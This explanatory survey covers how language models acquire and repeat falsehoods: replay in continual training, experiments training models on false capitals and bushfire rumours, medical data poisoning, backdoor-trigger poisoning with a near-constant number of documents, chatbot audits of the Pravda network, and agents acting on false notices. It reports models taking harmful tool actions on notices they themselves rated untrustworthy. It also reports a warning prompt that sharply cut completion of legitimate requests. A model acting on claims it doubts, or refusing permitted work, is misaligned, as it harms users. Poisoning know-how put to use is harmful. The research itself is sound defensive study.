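The competition changes when one version stops appearing. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed this case mathematically for a one-layer transformer. They assume that each fact links a subject and a relation to an answer, as when "John" and "field of study" are linked to "Math". In their model, training stores facts as frequencies attached to individual words, so "John" and the surrounding words in the sentence each acquire a certain strength of association with "Math".

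If continued pretraining uses only new documents, the stored associations move toward the frequencies in those documents, whatever the model knew before. Regularisation, a common remedy, penalises changes to weights that were important for the old knowledge. According to the analysis, this slows forgetting but in practice does not change where the associations end up. As predicted, stronger penalties in an experiment with synthetic biographies delayed the loss of old facts but did not prevent it.

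Replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new, changes the end point itself. If α is the share of new documents, the frequencies that the model approaches are

target frequencies = (1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies

The model matches the frequencies in the new mixture, so with a small share of "Paris" pages it would still give "Paris" some probability, but another answer would be more likely.

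Developers often lack the original data, so Wang and colleagues prompted the old model with informative fragments of the new documents and used its output as replay text. When half of the training mixture was replay, Pythia-160M still predicted the first word of 55.9% of the old answers, compared with 21.0% for an earlier method of generating replay. With only 10% replay, the figures were 22.0% and 12.9%. Replay therefore preserved only part of the old knowledge, and how much depended heavily on what the replayed text contained.

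The theory is also relevant to falsehoods that people repeat in different words. When each person had only one biography in the training data, Pythia-160M correctly predicted the first word of 15% of the answers in new wordings. With five differently worded biographies per person, it predicted 95%. Wang and colleagues argue that varied wording makes the sentence templates less informative, so the model relies more on the person's name. A hoax that websites copy word for word may therefore affect fewer of a model's answers than one that people retell in their own words.

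The derivation makes strong simplifications, such as single-word answers and a network far simpler than the ones developers use, although larger models showed the predicted patterns. It also deals with old and new information regardless of whether it is true, so replay would protect old mistakes as readily as old truths.

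## 2025 to 2026: web falsehoods in the answers of released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training texts and then tested the model on its own. The public mainly uses finished chatbots, many of which can search the web before they answer. If such a chatbot names Lyon as the capital of France, the error may be one it learned in training and stores in its weights, or it may come from a page it has just retrieved or from the user's message.

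### Telling the three routes apart

A tester can separate the routes by asking about the same fact several times and changing one condition at a time.

| Possible source of the error | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Ask a neutral question with web search switched off | The false answer appears with no page or hint to prompt it |
| A retrieved page | Switch search on, then repeat the test without the false page | The false answer disappears when the page does |
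| The user's message | Keep search off and build the false claim into the question | The false answer appears only with the loaded question |

A link to a false page is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can cite a page while rebutting it. The date of a claim can also help show where a model got it, since the model's weights cannot contain a claim that first appeared after its training data ended.

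NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which a false claim could reach chatbots by two routes at once. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The question contained the false claim, and a web search could return more copies of it. A model whose training data ended before June could not have learned either account of the shelling in training.

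To show that particular documents put a falsehood into a model's weights, researchers also have to compare the model with a copy that received the same training on true versions of those documents. They need this control because extra training can change a model whatever the texts contain.

### False capitals in direct answers and in a game

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used this control with eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They trained each model further on texts containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained a matched copy on texts that named the true capitals. The main comparison used 1,000 false statements about each country.

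A direct test compared the probabilities each model gave the two cities as completions of a sentence about the capital. After training on the false text, the models gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

They then tested whether the models would use the false capitals in a decision. In the game *Guess the Capital*, a board shows eight cities, including the true and the false capital. Without seeing the whole board, the model answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. The table gives percentages for four of the eight models.

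| Model | False capital chosen in the game, after true training | False capital chosen, after false training | True capital chosen, after true training | True capital chosen, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Across all eight models, training on the false statements raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points and lowered the share that ended with the true capital by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Some games ended instead with cities unrelated to the false statements, because a mix of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to a third city.

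The game's design explains part of the gap between the two tests, because it filters out occasional errors. Any two cities on the board have different answers to four of the seven questions, and the false capital normally beats the true one only if at least three of the model's answers to those four match it. If each answer had an independent probability of 0.1 of matching Berlin, this would happen in about 0.4% of games.

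But the gap already appeared in single answers. In the direct test, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 100% of the time. On one question in the game that separated the two capitals, it did so on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true text. The direct test also resembled the training sentences much more closely than the game did. As with the reversed celebrity questions, a model can learn a statement in one form and make much less use of it in another.

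### A correct answer can hide a change

The direct test also missed some effects of training on false statements. With 500 statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases in that test. For the smaller model, the choice switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those games came from these cases. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three games.

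Training shifted the false capital's probability relative to the true capital's by a similar amount in the cases that still passed the direct test and the cases that failed it, but the test recorded only whether the false capital had become more probable than the true one. In the cases that passed, the false capital's average log probability per token went from 18.4 below the true capital's to 0.15 below. In the cases that failed, it went from 16.4 below to 0.30 above.

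Tian and Rizoiu also tried to remove the false capitals with further training. After more than 2,000 steps on texts that did not mention the affected countries, the number of answers that began with a false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165. This agrees with the Google DeepMind finding that unrelated text does little to erase a false fact. Training on the true statements, by contrast, restored the correct direct answer in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

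In one version of the experiment, however, the repaired models picked the right capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing among eight cities. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. The repaired models' answers had become almost random, so they had apparently lost the ability to answer this kind of question about the affected countries. Their low score doesn't reflect a hidden belief in the false capitals, because they picked those in only 25 of 825 games. When the original training had placed the false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the repaired models chose correctly in 82.7% of games.

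### Real posts about the Australian bushfires

A rumour usually combines several claims, unlike a false capital, which is a single wrong word. During the bushfires of 2019 and 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, but only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The posts inflated the number and misstated what had happened to the people involved.

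Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts that did not include the false claim. They repeated each kind of training three times, which gave 36 answers per condition.

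| Training text | Answers that reported arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 false accounts came in response to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests. The results varied between the three training runs, with five, two and eight false accounts out of 12.

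In a further experiment, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led the model to report such arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 66.7% when it was 183. When passages gave 183 but described the people as facing charges, the model never reported arrests for arson, although it repeated the number in 41.7% of answers. A model can evidently learn the number and the claim about arson arrests independently. Each condition had only 12 answers, so the contrast between the two wordings matters more than the exact percentages.

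With further training, the models trained on the misleading posts mostly stopped giving the false number, 183, but their answers were usually still too high. They gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in three at a late one. The researchers also checked whether each reported number was above 50 and above 100, since the true figure, 24, is below both. The models were wrong in 78 of these 96 checks at the early checkpoint and 86 at the late one, because they now gave other numbers that were also too high. Models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 checks, so part of the error did not come from the posts.

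The experiment shows that models can learn ordinary rumours in training and repeat them without any cue. It covers one family of claims in research models, and Tian and Rizoiu do not suggest that any deployed model trained on these posts. Misleading text also made up a far larger share of the training data than a single rumour would in pretraining.

### Medical misinformation in a thousandth of a per cent of the data

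*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested a much smaller share of misinformation. According to NYU Langone Health, the hospital system where the work took place, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written false medical articles. The risk of medical harm rose significantly when as little as 0.001% of the training data was misinformation. TechSpot reports that the experiments covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

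Even 0.001% of a corpus of 100 billion words is a million words, enough for 2,000 false articles of 500 words each. These would be a tiny minority among pages about the capital of France, but they could outnumber the accurate pages about a rarely prescribed drug. Under frequency matching, the effect depends on the share of false pages among those on the same subject, which can be large even when their share of the whole corpus is tiny.

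The researchers assessed the models through a clinical review in which reviewers judged the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had written them. Standard medical benchmarks, in contrast, failed to detect the altered models. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with over 14,000 questions. Qwen3.5-9B, which had learned false capitals almost perfectly, scored only 0.31 percentage points below its matched copy, a difference well within the range of chance. Both copies scored about four points below the original model, so nearly all of the decline came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

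The medical team proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the technology site Hackster, the check could catch about 90% of harmful content. It examines answers after the model has written them, so nobody has to find the false documents. But it can only be as good as the database, and few subjects outside medicine have one as detailed.

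### When the number of documents matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that a roughly constant number of malicious documents was enough to alter all of them. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this dilution did not protect them.

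The documents taught the model to behave abnormally when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. This triggered behaviour differs from a factual belief in a way that matters for the 90/10 calculation. An artificial trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else on the web, so the malicious documents supply nearly all the text that follows it, however large the corpus becomes. But pages that name Lyon compete with pages that name Paris, and a larger corpus contains more pages that name Paris.

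The result is therefore consistent with frequency matching, and it does not show that a fixed number of web pages could change what a model learns about a well-documented fact, regardless of the model's size. It may be more relevant to subjects that hardly anyone has written about. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the malicious documents were mixed into the data.

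### Conflicting sources in the prompt

When a chatbot searches the web, it may have to answer from pages that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how much the named source of a claim matters in such cases. They gave 13 openly available models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each model had to choose between the two versions.

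The researchers first recorded the model's probabilities without any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change:

source preference = p(version A) with sources − p(version A) without sources

If the probability of version A rose from 50% to 70% when it came from a government agency and the other version came from a social media user, the preference for the agency would be 20 points. The people and sources were invented, so earlier knowledge could not favour either version.

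Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Government agencies came first in the overall ranking. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Repetition could reverse these preferences, and it mattered much more than the number of people who supported the claim. When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The preference shifted by an average of 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Two copies from two different users had a similar effect, with a shift of 34 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only six points, and the models still favoured the government's version.

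Telling the models to judge the credibility of sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and also gave it a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, while the preference for the government source fell only from 29.6 to 21.5.

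In these tests, models had to choose between two equally plausible versions without writing out any reasoning. A chatbot that can explain a disagreement between sources might handle it better. Retrieved pages also often contradict something the model already knows, but the experiment deliberately excluded such cases.

### Repeating a source that nobody should trust

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) let models write their own answers and decline a question. The researchers generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan, and labelled each with a web address. In the prompt, they warned the model to ignore untrustworthy sources.

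The test has three tasks. In one, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should say it does not know. In another, a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. The third is to write a factual summary without using the unreliable document. The table gives error rates in per cent for documents in the style of a fan fiction website, with *Britannica* as the reliable source where there was one.

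| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | *Britannica* contradicts fan fiction | Summary using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always chose *Britannica* when it was available. Without a reliable alternative, they repeated a number from a short story nearly every time. All the models could identify the better sources when researchers asked directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a caution about fan fiction, but its summary still used a detail from the story.

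The worst column needs careful interpretation, because a user who asks about a supplied document may want the document's answer, and models usually learn to give it. Here, however, the prompt told them not to. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The pattern still matters for web search, because a false story can be the only available account of an event.

### Audits of the Pravda network

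A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda (Russian for "truth") became the best-known test of this problem. It launched in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). They described the campaign as a deliberate attempt to get into the data that chatbots retrieve.

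The audit used 15 false claims and collected 450 answers, of which 56 linked directly to Pravda articles, according to Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume sunt infectate*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

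Those 56 answers, about 12% of the total, show that some chatbots retrieved pages from the network, but not that the pages caused the false answers, because some of the answers that cited Pravda also corrected it. The audit also cannot show that the articles changed any model's weights. To check, the testers would have had to ask the same questions with search switched off, and a model that still repeated the claim could have learned it from another source.

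Some researchers consider the threat of manipulation overstated and attribute such results mainly to gaps in search coverage. If reliable outlets have written nothing about an obscure claim, a search for it returns mostly pages that promote it. The chatbot is then in the situation tested by the hardest SMeL task, where the only source with an answer is a bad one. On this view, the best remedy is for reliable outlets to report more on neglected subjects. The evidence for this view comes from a small, preliminary audit.

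The two explanations lead to different predictions. If coverage is the main problem, chatbots should do well on claims that fact-checkers and large news organisations have discussed, however many copies of them the network publishes. If flooding works by itself, more copies should produce more false answers even on well-covered subjects. The experiments by Schuster and colleagues make it plausible that repetition has some effect, since a search can return the same article from several of the network's 150 domains. Both explanations may be right about the same false answer, because a propaganda network can fill a gap in coverage.

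### Later audits and the latest figures

In a NewsGuard audit later in 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Mezha's Ukrainian report *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*. The rates ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40%.

McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard attributed the increase to a change in how the chatbots answered: earlier versions had declined some questions or pointed out that their data was out of date, while newer ones drew on live search results. A chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a falsehood, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse at recognising falsehoods, nor does it suggest that more falsehoods had entered their weights.

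The most recent test gave better results. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and Google's Gemini traced it to a Russian disinformation campaign.

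NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines by counting how often each left a false narrative entirely unchallenged. Chatbots did so less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. A chatbot's false answer is therefore not always worse than what a user would have found without the chatbot.

The NPR result is not directly comparable with the earlier 33% and 35%, because the claims were different and a chatbot that fails to debunk a narrative has not necessarily repeated it. Like TruthfulQA, these tests use questions selected because they are likely to produce errors, so they do not measure how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. They are useful for showing how current products handle recent, deliberately spread falsehoods, most of which were probably too new for the models to have learned in training.

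### False claims that the user supplies

A user can also pass on a false claim without knowing it, for example by forwarding a message about a changed payment deadline and asking an assistant to deal with it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 196 invented notices of this kind, each paired with a legitimate one. The model first rated the notice's credibility from one to seven. It was then given simulated tools for making payments, sending messages or updating a calendar, and asked to act on the notice.

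Low ratings did not reliably prevent harmful actions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most cautious model, still carried out the harmful action for 27% of the notices it had rated three or lower, and Qwen3-14B did so for 99%. As in the SMeL test, a model could recognise an unreliable source and use it anyway.

Asking the models to rate a claim's credibility made them more careful. Without that step, harmful actions became 15 percentage points more common on average, and Gemini's rate rose from 29% to 48%. A test that starts by asking for a rating may therefore overstate how safely a model handles such claims in ordinary use.

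A warning in the prompt significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also interfered with legitimate requests. With the warning, Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%, so some of the apparent improvement came from the model doing less overall.

These notices were false but often plausible, and a model's training data could not show whether an invented organisation had moved a meeting. The results are therefore more about caution with unverified instructions than resistance to claims that contradict what a model has learned.

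### What filtering and post-training can change

Developers can try to remove falsehoods before training or change a model's behaviour afterwards. Filtering lowers the share of false pages only if it removes them at a higher rate than true ones. In the example with 90 "Paris" and 10 "Lyon" documents, a filter that removes nine "Lyon" documents and no "Paris" ones lowers the expected probability of "Lyon" from 10% to about 1%, whereas a filter that removes half of each kind leaves it at 10%.

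The bushfire experiment shows why this is difficult. A filter for the false number 183 would keep a post that gave the correct number, 24, but described those people as arrested for arson. In the experiment, that wording was enough to teach the model the false story. The filter might also remove accurate reports that 183 people had faced legal action.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from false documents. Tian and Rizoiu cite earlier pretraining research in which some effects of such documents survived both instruction tuning and preference training. In their own study, several models were instruction-tuned before they saw the false capitals, and these models learned the falsehoods almost as completely as the base models did. This tests only whether instruction tuning protects a model from falsehoods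 it sees later, not whether it removes those learned in pretraining, which normally comes first.

There is better evidence that post-training affects how models use the text in their prompts. In the SMeL test, the reasoning models usually did better than the others when sources contradicted each other, while larger models in the same family were not clearly better than smaller ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman think written reasoning helps because the model can base its answer on its own assessment of each source. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training for reasoning.

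Kanaan and colleagues finetuned two models to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine ones. They trained control models for the same amount on genuine notices only. When the models first rated a message's credibility, the finetuning reduced harmful actions in response to real scam messages and false claims that were not in the training data. Without the rating, the reduction was smaller, and for Llama-3.1-8B it varied between training runs.

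Differences between commercial chatbots suggest that developers' choices matter too. In NewsGuard's later 2025 audit, the error rates of Claude and Pi differed by 47 percentage points on the same topics. But the products differ in their training data, post-training, search systems and willingness to decline a question, and the audit cannot show how much each of these contributed to the gap.
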